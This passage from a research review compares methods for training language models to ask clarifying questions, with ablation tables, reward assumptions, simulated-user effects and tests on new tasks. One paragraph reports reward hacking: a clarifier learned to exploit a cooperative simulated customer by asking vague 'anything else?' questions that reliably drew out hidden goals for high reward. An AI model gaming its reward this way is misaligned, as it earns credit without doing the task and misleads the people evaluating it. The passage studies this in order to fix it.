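| Version of CIGAsk (7 billion parameters) | Answer score | Answer score after asking | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the reward for how to ask | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
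| Without the reward for when to ask | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Both, but the changing model computes the gain | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

Removing the reward for when to ask mainly makes the model stop asking. It also roughly doubles the share of questions that fail, often because the model answers its own question without waiting for the user. Removing the reward for how to ask makes the questions less useful. This effect is much larger in the smaller model, whose answer score after asking falls almost to zero. The last row supports using a fixed copy to compute the gain, although Deng and colleagues got an improvement without one.

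These differences are less certain than they look, because each figure comes from a single training run. Changing the reward for when to ask from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5 lowered the answer score to about 0.70, a bigger drop than removing the other reward caused. Either the method needs careful tuning or results vary a lot from run to run.

Since about 84% of the requests are clear, an asking rate of 26% on clear requests means that roughly three in five of the model's questions were unnecessary, for a precision of about 39%. The same method did much better with another base model, Gemma 2 9B, which asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, for a precision of about 83%.

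### What the rewards take for granted

Both methods need the right answer or the true goal to compute their rewards, though only during training. This makes them harder to apply to a request to make a web page look better, which has many right answers, than to a question about a financial table, which has one. A user may also not have a fixed goal until they see a first version. Because the rewards depend on a goal that existed before the question, a question that helps someone decide what they want would earn little.

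CIGAsk also needs labels for ambiguity. Li and colleagues point out that the labels reflect the annotators' judgment, so a model may behave unevenly with people who phrase things differently. They suggest estimating ambiguity from how much a model's sampled answers vary. That would remove the need for labels but bring back the problem CONTRA tries to solve, since answers can also vary because the model makes mistakes.

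The simulated user may be the weakest part of the training setup, because a model can learn to exploit it. When Deng and colleagues trained their clarifier with τ-Bench's standard simulated customer, it learned to ask whether the customer had anything else to add. The cooperative customer responded by revealing the next part of the hidden goal, so the vague question earned a high reward every time. They switched to a stricter one that answers vague questions with replies such as "No, that's all."

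A simulated user can also give wrong replies. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a 7-billion-parameter model, the results hardly changed. With a 3-billion-parameter model as the user, the trained model asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests and its answer score fell to 0.677. In eight conversations checked by hand, the 3-billion-parameter model gave a reply that fit its intended meaning only once. For example, when asked which period it meant, it gave the fiscal year 2019 instead of the first to the second quarter. A good question followed by a wrong reply earns little or no reward, so the model being trained learns that asking doesn't help.

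Neither reward measures the burden a question places on the person who answers it. In Deng and colleagues' method, any question that raises the log-probability of the goal even slightly gets a higher reward than not asking. CIGAsk penalizes asking about a clear request, but in the main experiments the model can ask up to three questions about an ambiguous one with no penalty for the extra questions. Kobalczyk and colleagues include the burden of asking in their formula, but they set it to the same value for every question, so it doesn't affect which one the model asks. A reward closer to the ask-or-act rule would subtract the value of the user's time and penalize more damaging mistakes more heavily.

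### New tasks and real people

The airline tasks are the best available test of whether a trained model asks useful questions in a new domain. Deng and colleagues paired their clarifier with five agents, though it had trained on conversations with only one of them. On average, it raised the share of completed tasks from 24.5% to 29.9% on airline tasks and from 22.8% to 24.2% on retail tasks. All five agents improved in both domains. An untrained clarifier with more than four times as many parameters slightly lowered both averages. The larger gain in the unfamiliar airline domain is surprising, but it amounts to fewer than three of the 50 tasks per agent.

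Li and colleagues used CIGAsk's training method on two more sets of ambiguous questions and again got better answers. They retrained the model for each set, so these results show that the training method carries over, but not whether the learned behavior does. They also tested the model trained on financial tables on two new sets of general-knowledge questions. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of one set and 9.4% of the other, and it answered about as accurately as before training. When asked who won the best director Oscar "this month", for instance, it asked which year. The model therefore didn't start asking about everything, but the test didn't measure whether it recognized the ambiguous questions.

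Neither group tested its model with real people, and both list noisier or more realistic replies as future work. Human users may misread a question, answer only half of it or change their minds. The experiment with the unreliable simulated user shows that such replies can spoil training, but it doesn't show how a model trained on reliable replies would cope with an unreliable person. Testing that would require keeping the model fixed and changing only the user.
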